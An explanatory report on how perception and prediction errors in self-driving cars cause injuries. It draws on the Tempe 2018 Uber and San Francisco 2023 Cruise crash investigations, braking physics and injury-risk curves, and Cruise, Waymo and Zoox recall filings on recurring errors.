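# Failsafes for self-driving cars when perception or prediction goes wrong, and how to validate them before deployment

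## How self-driving cars predict motion and how a wrong prediction injures someone

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. Engineers call the hardware and software that does this an automated driving system (ADS). The term covers only systems that do all the driving, with nobody expected to watch the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is not an ADS, because a person in the driver's seat has to stay ready to take over. Developers design an ADS for a limited set of roads, speeds, weather and hours, which they call its operational design domain (ODD). Several companies now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The best known, Waymo, had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

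A car at 40 mph covers almost 18 metres a second and needs more than 20 metres to stop, so it often has to start braking for a pedestrian before she is in its way. An ADS therefore continually predicts where everyone nearby will be over the next few seconds and plans the car's path around those predictions. If a prediction is wrong, the car can hit someone even when every sensor, computer and brake is working as designed.

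### From sensor data to braking

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules, each passing its result to the next. Suppose a woman is walking along the pavement towards a crossing as the car approaches. Perception begins when the cameras record her as a patch of pixels and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, returns a small cluster of points. Detection software then marks out the space she occupies, and a classifier labels her "pedestrian". In the last step of perception, a tracker links this detection to earlier ones to calculate her speed and heading.

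Motion prediction then combines her track with the map and the positions of other road users, and outputs several possible paths, usually with a probability for each. To use invented numbers, it might give 0.90 to her continuing along the pavement, 0.08 to her turning onto the crossing and 0.02 to her standing still. The planner then chooses the car's path and speed, and a controller turns these into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats many times a second.

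If a pedestrian has an 8% chance of stepping into the road, a sensible response is somewhere between braking hard and ignoring the risk, such as slowing early enough that the car can still stop. Braking hard every time would make the car nearly useless on a busy street and more likely to be hit from behind. Ignoring the risk would mean that, in eight of every hundred such cases, the car would drive towards someone stepping into the road without having slowed. But the middle course only works if the 8% is roughly right. If 40 in 100 such pedestrians really step out, the predicted risk is five times too low, and the car may brake too late even if the planner responds correctly to the prediction.

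### End-to-end models

A chain of modules makes it easier to investigate why a car hit someone, because engineers can look up what the perception module detected, which label it assigned and which paths the predictor considered. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists this traceability among the benefits of modular design, but also notes the drawback that a detector that outputs only a box and a label discards the rest of the scene. The predictor may then have no information about whether the woman is looking at her phone or over her shoulder at the traffic. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers may tune perception for detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning.

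End-to-end models avoid these handovers by training one network to turn sensor data into a planned path or driving commands. Training adjusts every layer of the network to reduce the error in that final output. Tesla took this approach in 2024 with version 12 of its software, in which, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. In the purest form of this design, no separate stage predicts the pedestrian's path. The network may well compute something equivalent, since it has to slow for people who are about to cross, but the result is spread over many internal values, so an engineer cannot read it directly.

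Purely end-to-end designs are probably rarer than the marketing suggests. Guan and colleagues find that many influential "end-to-end" systems keep intermediate structure and train it to improve the final driving behaviour. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) distinguishes methods that skip perception and prediction from methods that learn them as side tasks, partly to make the network easier to interpret. These side tasks help with interpretation, but they show only what one branch of the network computed, and the planning branch may have relied on something else.

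Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but still outputs explicit objects, which other software can check while the car drives. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that pure end-to-end networks risk "black box failures". Waymo has a commercial interest in that warning. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as rivals building end-to-end systems, and observes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with a long head start. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that both camps exaggerate their differences, and points to a "safety expert" subsystem in Wayve's own diagram. Regardless of Waymo's interest, a developer can compare a prediction with what happened only if the system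 outputs the prediction, and otherwise can test only how the car drives.

### The errors that matter

The simplest error is a missed object. Detectors often miss an object for a frame or two, and trackers fill the gap by assuming the object is still there. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a case in which a car is stopped ahead. The tracker drops the car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. The average miss rate is therefore a poor measure of danger, because a single miss is harmless in this case and the risk depends heavily on whether misses cluster.

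If the classifier labels a pedestrian as a cyclist or a vehicle, the predictor applies the wrong assumptions about how she moves. This kind of error played a part in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Errors in speed or heading also put the predicted position in the wrong place. For example, if a pedestrian is walking at 1.5 m/s, a heading error of 20 degrees misplaces her by about 1.6 metres after three seconds, which can be the difference between the kerb and the lane.

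*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) measured how perception errors affect collisions. In 18,356 simulations, an automated car had to cross a one-way street used by five vehicles with right of way. Corruption of the perception output was enabled in 9,661 of them. Missed vehicles, blind regions, phantom vehicles, angular errors and delays of roughly 0.3 or 0.6 seconds all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Errors in the estimated distance of the other vehicles brought the cars closer together but did not significantly increase collisions. The relative danger of these errors may differ for pedestrians, who were not simulated, and some of the distortions were crude, with distances wrong by up to 100%.

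A prediction can also be wrong when perception is perfect. A woman at the kerb may wait or cross, and her position and speed can be identical in both cases. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that whether another driver will yield or cut in can also change abruptly, and that the available measurements may not allow a reliable forecast. More training data helps less with this error than with the others, because part of the uncertainty concerns a decision the person has not yet made. Developers can aim for well-calibrated probabilities (events given an 8% probability happen about 8% of the time) and a planner that keeps a safe response available for each plausible outcome.

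Sensors cannot detect a road user who is hidden from view. Careful human drivers slow down beside a row of parked vans because someone might be behind them, and Zheng and colleagues express the same idea mathematically by shrinking the set of states that count as safe where something blocks the view. A system can also lose track of someone it saw a moment ago because it discards the information it had. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30% of road users in nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, are fully unobservable at any given time step. In the paper's example, a pedestrian near a crosswalk passes behind an obstruction and an end-to-end model called SparseDrive drops him from the scene, so the planner no longer accounts for him.

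Models lose track of hidden people partly because standard nuScenes scoring counts detections of them as false alarms. Papais and colleagues added the hidden road users back into the data and built a model that keeps track of them. Its detection score for them rose from 0 to 0.249, where 1 would be perfect. The improvement doesn't extend to people who change course abruptly while out of sight.

Developers cannot cure all this by making detection more sensitive, since a lower threshold produces more phantom objects and more hard braking for nothing.

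All of these errors can occur without a broken part, and the car industry has a separate standard for them. ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers systems that behave dangerously without a fault because their specification or performance falls short. An older series, ISO 26262, covers hardware and software malfunctions. In one example from ISO 21448, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. In the standard's terms, the circumstances that led to the mistake are the "triggering condition", and the limited accuracy they exposed is the "performance insufficiency".

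Engineers cannot tell from the symptom alone which standard applies. Nascimento and colleagues point out that an overloaded processor or a camera that has drifted out of alignment can also cause objects to be detected late or in the wrong place. The cause still matters a lot for failsafes, because a routine health check will find a dead lidar but not a wrong label that properly working software computed from valid sensor data.

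### What one second costs

The harm from a late or wrong prediction follows from school physics. A car at speed v with constant braking a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 40 mph (17.9 m/s) and 7 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road, that comes to about 23 metres. If the obstacle is closer than that, and the car has only a distance d in which to brake, it hits at

v_impact = √(v² − 2ad)

A car travelling at 17.9 m/s (40 mph) and braking at 7 m/s² stops 7 metres short of a pedestrian 30 metres ahead if it recognises her immediately. If it recognises her one second late, it travels 17.9 metres before braking and has 12.1 left. It then hits her at √(320.4 − 169.4), or 12.3 m/s (about 27 mph).

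*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) gives formulas for estimating injury risk from impact speed. Monfort and Mueller fitted the formulas to 202 US crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck a pedestrian aged 16 or over, and reweighted the data because their sources contained too many severe cases. The last column below uses their formula for serious or fatal injury, with vehicle height and the pedestrian's age and sex set to the sample average.

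| Recognition late by | Distance left to brake | Impact speed | Risk of serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 21.1 m | 11 mph | about 6% |
| 0.75 s | 16.6 m | 21 mph | about 22% |
| 1 s | 12.1 m | 27 mph | about 42% |
| 1.5 s | 3.2 m | 37 mph | about 75% |

The car has about 0.4 seconds to spare, and after that the risk climbs fast. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls evenly with distance, so a car loses most of its speed in the last few metres before it stops. If it brakes late, it hits the pedestrian before it can cover those metres. At the sample's average speed of 27 mph, Monfort and Mueller estimate a 29% risk of serious or fatal injury for a car of median height and 60% for a median pickup. The risk of death starts to rise at higher speeds, but then rises steeply. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary from the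 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), where the study originated, puts it at 1% at 20 mph, 19% at 35 mph and over 80% at 50 mph. The sample is small and leaves out children, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the shape of the curve.

At 30 mph, the same one-second error would have hurt nobody. The car would have travelled 13.4 metres during the delay and another 12.9 while braking, stopping with almost 4 metres to spare. In this example, the car can stop in time at speeds below about 33 mph. Slowing down while a prediction is uncertain therefore protects people even if nobody ever discovers the error.

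Perception errors therefore also differ greatly in importance. Stopping from 40 mph in 12.1 metres would take about 13 m/s², nearly twice the braking assumed here and more than ordinary tyres can deliver. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores missed objects by how hard the car would have to brake, and phantom objects by how much speed the car loses needlessly. In two recorded datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the paper's chosen thresholds. A test programme that counts all errors equally will mostly count errors that endanger nobody.

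### Failsafes, fallbacks and unfamiliar conditions

A failsafe is any layer meant to limit harm after perception, prediction or planning goes wrong, such as an independent check on the planned path. A fallback is the behaviour a system switches to when it can no longer drive as intended. It is meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state. UN drafters now prefer the term "mitigated risk condition", which appears in a proposed amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. This name is arguably better because a car stopped in a traffic lane still carries some risk.

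ISO defines fallback as a response to a failure, or to the detection of an insufficiency or of potentially hazardous behaviour. If no part has failed and the wrong prediction goes undetected, no fallback begins.

Detection is likely to be hardest under distribution shift, when the conditions a model encounters on the road differ from the data it was built or tested on. A new city, snow or an unfamiliar kind of scooter can cause this shift, and so can the car's own driving. Guan and colleagues describe how a model trained to imitate human drivers strays a little from what a human would have done, reaches situations that are rare in its training data, and makes further errors there until the car leaves its route or crashes. Restricting the ODD gives some protection, but a label such as "dry roads, daytime, city centre" cannot list everything that might affect a predictor.

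No single kind of evidence can settle whether failsafes will work against such errors. Crash investigations establish causes in detail, but only for a few events. Recall filings show which errors recur, and operating records show which safeguards developers have installed against them. A mathematical proof holds only if its assumptions about how people move are correct. Benchmarks, simulations and track tests cover many more situations, but under conditions that differ from real traffic. Fleet statistics measure actual harm, but only once the cars are on the road. Because these kinds of evidence have such different weaknesses, a developer or regulator needs to examine each one separately before combining them to decide whether to release the cars.

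## Crash investigations: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

Two crashes have produced unusually detailed public evidence of how perception or prediction errors injure people. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a woman whom another car had just hit. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. Investigators found no failed sensor, computer or brake in either car, so both crashes involved the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers.

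### Tempe, second by second

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the Tempe crash from the car's own logs. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own sensors and software. On mapped test routes the software did all the driving, while an Uber employee sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car was going about 45 mph, the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. A 49-year-old woman was walking across the road from the left, where there was no crosswalk. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

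| Time before impact | Speed | Label given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | stationary |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
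| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | bicycle | fully in the car's lane |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | bicycle | fully in the car's lane |

The car hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed by a few miles an hour, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

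The sensors first detected her when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, which left plenty of room to stop. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash explains why the predictions were so poor. Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a "goal" typical of its label. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Speed and direction can't be calculated from a single position, so after each change the software initially treated the woman as standing still.

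When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the goal attached to it was wrong. The software predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", treating them as stationary and ignoring them unless they were directly in the car's path.

The correct label might not have solved the problem either, because Uber's software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted a crossing from her measured speed, but only if it had labelled her a pedestrian continuously, and it never labelled her a pedestrian at all. Joining up her successive positions, whatever the label, would probably have shown her walking towards the car's lane.

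By 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in that lane. The software treated her as a stationary obstacle and planned to pass to the right of her, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later, that path was no longer possible, and the software first classed the situation as an emergency.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber had set two limits on automatic braking. Deceleration could not exceed 7 m/s², about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road. Jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, could not exceed 5 m/s³. The software classified a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require exceeding either limit.

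In an emergency, the software held back its planned braking for one second or until the operator took control, a delay Uber called "action suppression." During the delay, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need.

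After that second, if the car could still avoid the collision within the two limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The design did not allow hard braking merely to make a crash less severe, because Uber relied on the operator as the main protection in an emergency. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Under this design, a hazard that the software recognised very late got less braking than one it recognised slightly earlier. The jerk limit made things worse, because at 5 m/s³ a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was then about 22 metres from the woman. If it had started braking at once within both limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted after the crash, the impact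 speed would have been about 23 mph. On Monfort and Mueller's curve for an average vehicle, that lowers the risk of serious or fatal injury from roughly 70% to a little under 30%.

The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable in a system that still made errors. It objected to combining the pause with a ban on braking to reduce the severity of a crash, when Uber had also removed other protections.

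One of these was Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which could warn a driver and brake for pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said that the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and that the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

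Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided better evidence by recreating the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it, so a factory system with far fewer sensors than Uber's might have saved her.

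### The operator as a backup

The remaining protection was the operator at the wheel, whose phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she looked down again about six seconds before the crash. She looked up with about one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash.

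It also found that Uber should have expected something like this. People are very bad at watching an automated system for rare failures, and they get worse as the failures become rarer. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one, partly to run more cars. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom looked at the recordings. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy.

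So the software delayed braking to give the operator time to act, but it did not warn her of the danger. Even an operator who was watching the road would have had to notice it on her own.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with the maximum test speed cut from 45 mph to 25 mph. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber also removed action suppression, let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

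At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. The NTSB reports that the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian when she was about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, early enough to avoid her.

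This is good evidence that the new software handles this crash scenario, but Uber ran the test itself, on a case its engineers had been studying for months. The September version also contained other changes, so the result cannot be credited to any single fix. Uber also said that removing action suppression had not led to more false alarms, but it could report only on driving at up to 25 mph, and false alarms at 45 mph were the more serious worry.

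### San Francisco: the first impact

Most of what is known about the Cruise crash comes from documents the company commissioned. Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company dealt with regulators, together with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the various timelines and reached harsher conclusions. He is a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and had no outside funding for the work.

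The empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Nissan on the left. When the light turned green, both set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A woman stepped onto the crosswalk against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane in 2.6 seconds and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver then fled.

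The Cruise car had been tracking the woman correctly for more than 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her. Almost two seconds before the impact, the car's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision. The individual predictions were reasonably good, but the software checked only whether the woman or the Nissan would enter the Cruise car's own path, not whether they might hit each other.

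As the woman tumbled, the software began to lose track of her. It last identified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. It commanded the car to brake 0.25 seconds before impact because it had detected something unidentified in the space ahead. The car was then traveling at 19.1 mph, and it hit her at 18.6 mph.

According to Exponent, the car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had issued a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed 6.55 metres ahead. It did so about half a second later. A human driver would probably have done worse, since Exponent puts the typical reaction time at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds even for a hazard the driver expects. Exponent also concludes that the crash may have been unavoidable even if the car had responded to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before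 the last moment to brake.

Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating earlier, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while the woman was crossing its lane. The software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She was, but accelerating left the car less time to respond to the next collision. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and Koopman thinks the car may have broken it.

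### How the fallback made the injuries worse

Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a collision in one of several ways, depending on what the car had hit, which part of the car had made contact and how severe the collision seemed. In some cases the car would stay where it was, and in others it would move out of traffic to reach a minimal risk condition at the side of the road.

The software worked out where the impact had occurred from the last position at which it had tracked the woman. By then she was so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore calculated that she was beside the car and recorded a side impact, which triggered a pull-over instead of an emergency stop.

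The pull-over should still have been harmless, because the car was already in the outermost lane and had nowhere further to go. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept it as a suitable place to stop. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off with the woman underneath, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's software based this decision on an incorrect position for the woman relative to the car. Its classification of her played no part, unlike the changing labels in Tempe, because after a collision the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian or cyclist. Applying the lesson of Tempe by making the software cautious about unidentified objects would therefore not have prevented the dragging.

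The car stopped because the woman's body was resisting its movement. One wheel spun, and the wheel-speed sensors gave conflicting readings. About 5.8 seconds after first contact, the software registered this as a malfunction and began to stop the car, which took another three seconds. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The check that limited the harm was intended for faulty equipment and helped only by luck, as the software still had no indication that anyone was under the car. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

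Remote assistance could not help either, because the car was already pulling over when staff in Arizona got a video and audio connection, within five seconds of the impact. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every nearby pedestrian is, including underneath it, and that a short wait for remote staff is worth the disruption to traffic. He suggests that Cruise may have favoured a quick pull-over because the public had criticised its cars for blocking streets. Exponent itself concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

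Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on 2 November, covers 950 driving systems. It describes the defect as pulling over when the car should stay put, for example after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground in its path. Cruise said its new collision-detection software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. As the filing describes it, this remedy addresses the dragging but not the earlier failure to predict that the Nissan would hit the woman.

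### Mechanism and frequency

The Tempe investigation established the sequence of events by which an error led to an injury. Using the car's logs, the NTSB traced the wrong prediction to a specific rule about discarding old positions, which crash totals could not have revealed. The logs also showed that protections that might each have looked adequate alone depended on each other. Action suppression makes some sense when the operator is alert, and a distracted operator is less dangerous in a car that brakes for itself.

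How far each account can be trusted depends on who controlled the evidence. The NTSB reached its own conclusions, although Uber supplied the data and representatives of Uber and Volvo sat on the technical group. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, observes that the firm's report leaves out GM's internal discussions entirely. Exponent relied on information from Cruise and did not vouch for its accuracy. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. If he is right, the findings that embarrass the company, such as the faulty map and the visible legs, are probably the most reliable.

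Cruise's behavior at the time also gives some reason for suspicion. More than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October, according to Quinn Emanuel. Cruise tried to show regulators a video that included the dragging but did not mention it aloud, and connection problems probably kept some of them from seeing the video properly. Its first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the briefings.

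Even an honest investigation of one crash provides very little evidence of how often the underlying failure occurs. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators said they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The software may have discarded a pedestrian's history many times without consequences. To estimate the risk, an investigator would need to know how often that happened, and how often an operator or a change in the pedestrian's pace prevented a collision.

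By Cruise's count, the San Francisco crash was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. If such events occur independently at a constant rate, one event in five million miles gives a 95% confidence interval from about one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that the collision-detection defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. It based this estimate on a review of past driving and on simulations, which can narrow the range only if they correctly represent how often people end up on the ground in front of a car. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between about 5% and 39%, so the crash neither confirms the estimate nor rules it out.

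The same problem arises when deriving a general rule from the San Francisco crash. Staying put would clearly have been better for this woman. But after other collisions, a car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or may block an ambulance, and an investigation of a pull-over that went wrong does not include those cases. To choose between staying put and pulling over, a developer would have to compare their results over many collisions.

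## Recall filings: recurring errors and whether the fixes worked

Recall filings contain much less detail than crash investigations, but there are more of them. A company that recalls its driving software has to explain the error and the fix, and state how many cars were running the software. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox have all filed recalls for similar errors. For two of Waymo's recalls, later events give some evidence of whether the fix worked. In both cases, cars kept making much the same mistake.

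When a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, including one in software, US law requires it to notify NHTSA and repair them free of charge. A robotaxi company usually owns its whole fleet and can update it remotely, so a recall may not take any cars off the road. Waymo finished updating its cars for the school bus recall on 17 November 2025, more than three weeks before it filed the recall.

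The filing still has legal consequences. In *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), a letter to Waymo about another recall, NHTSA reminds the company that it may not introduce vehicles with a reported defect into commerce until it has fixed them, and that it must send the agency eight quarterly progress reports. If NHTSA doubts that a fix was adequate, it can open an investigation called a recall query.

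### Wrong predictions about other vehicles

On 3 June 2022, a Cruise car began an unprotected left turn, which crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. A Toyota Prius was approaching in the right-turn lane at 40 mph, 15 mph over the limit. According to The Washington Times (2022), the Cruise software predicted that the Prius would enter the car's path and braked hard. The Prius went straight instead of turning and hit the right rear of the Cruise car, which had stopped in its path. Cruise suspended unprotected left turns, updated all 80 of its cars by 6 July and then gradually reintroduced the turns.

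A car in a turn lane nearly always turns, and Cruise's software had made 123,560 unprotected left turns before this crash. But the Prius's speed suggested that it might not turn. A car has to slow to roughly 15 mph to get round an ordinary city corner, so the faster it is going near the junction, the less likely it is to turn. Cruise said that the software had chosen the less dangerous of the two risks present before the Prius changed direction. That may be a fair defence of the planner, but it relied on a prediction that gave too little weight to the chance of a driver breaking the rules.

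In 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. The bus had two sections joined by a flexible connection. Cruise said the car braked too late because its software relied on a prediction of how the front section would move, instead of the actual movement of the rear section directly ahead (Wessling, 2023, *Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis in response to crash with bus*). The software had recognised that the bus could bend, so it predicted that the rear section would follow the front section's path, and it kept relying on its prediction for the front after the rear section blocked the car's view of it.

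Cruise had a fix on its cars two days after the crash. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the error "exceptionally rare" because the cars had driven over a million miles without another such collision. He blamed a particular combination of positions, speed and timing, in which the bus slowed within a few seconds of its front section disappearing from view. Cruise's simulations suggested that even very similar situations would seldom end in a crash. These findings are reasonable evidence that the exact sequence was rare, but weaker evidence about the general fault of trusting an old prediction over a current measurement.

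In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck while a tow truck was pulling it backwards. According to NHTSA's letter, the software could inaccurately predict the movement of a towed vehicle. A likely explanation is that a predictor normally uses the direction a vehicle faces to predict where it will go, which is misleading for a truck travelling backwards. Waymo updated all 444 affected cars by 12 January 2024, a month before it reported the defect.

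Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, recalled its software in April 2025 because it could wrongly predict the movement of a vehicle that approaches slowly at a right angle and then stops. *Recall 25E029000* (2025) says that the Zoox car might then be unable to avoid a crash. The filing gives little detail, but human drivers face a similar problem when a car creeps out of a side road. The car may stop at the edge, stop halfway across the lane or pull out, and its early movement looks much the same in all three cases. Zoox had updated its driverless cars on public roads by 17 April.

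### The hidden officer and the closed lanes

Waymo's recalls in 2026 mostly concern scenes that the software misread or responded to badly. On 8 May, an officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives this account of recall 26E087. AutoSpies is not a strong source, but a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms that the car had followed the officer's directions before it temporarily lost sight of the officer.

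Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* includes a federal report that probably describes the same collision. It covers a crash that month involving a Waymo car at an intersection in Austin, Texas, where police were directing traffic. The report gives a speed of 8 mph and records damage but no injuries.

This failure resembles the one that Papais and colleagues studied, in which a model loses track of a pedestrian who passes out of sight. Here the car had to remember both where the officer stood and what the officer had instructed, and treat the instruction as binding until the officer withdrew it. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash, which left a known error on the road for months. Cruise fixed its bus error in two days, but that left little time for testing.

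The closed-lane problem began in Phoenix, where one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway roadworks. Waymo restricted its freeway driving while it made changes. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane. Waymo stopped freeway trips again and decided in June to recall 3,871 cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

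Those two causes need different fixes, because a better detector does not help a car that sees the cones but still drives between them. Waymo said it had improved both recognition and priorities, and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. It also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned construction zones and let remote staff help more if a car entered one. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

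The problem recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In early November, a Waymo car also tried to overtake police running a rolling roadblock and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

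Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere, and on 19 November it filed recall 26E086 for all 4,488 of its driverless cars. It reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents. As of 30 November it was still working on a fix and keeping its cars off freeways. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* adds that testing on freeways will continue with trained specialists on board.

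Waymo judged the June update good enough to put passengers back on freeways, but the 11 autumn incidents show that it did not solve the problem. The update may still have reduced incidents per mile, since Waymo may have been driving many more freeway miles by then.

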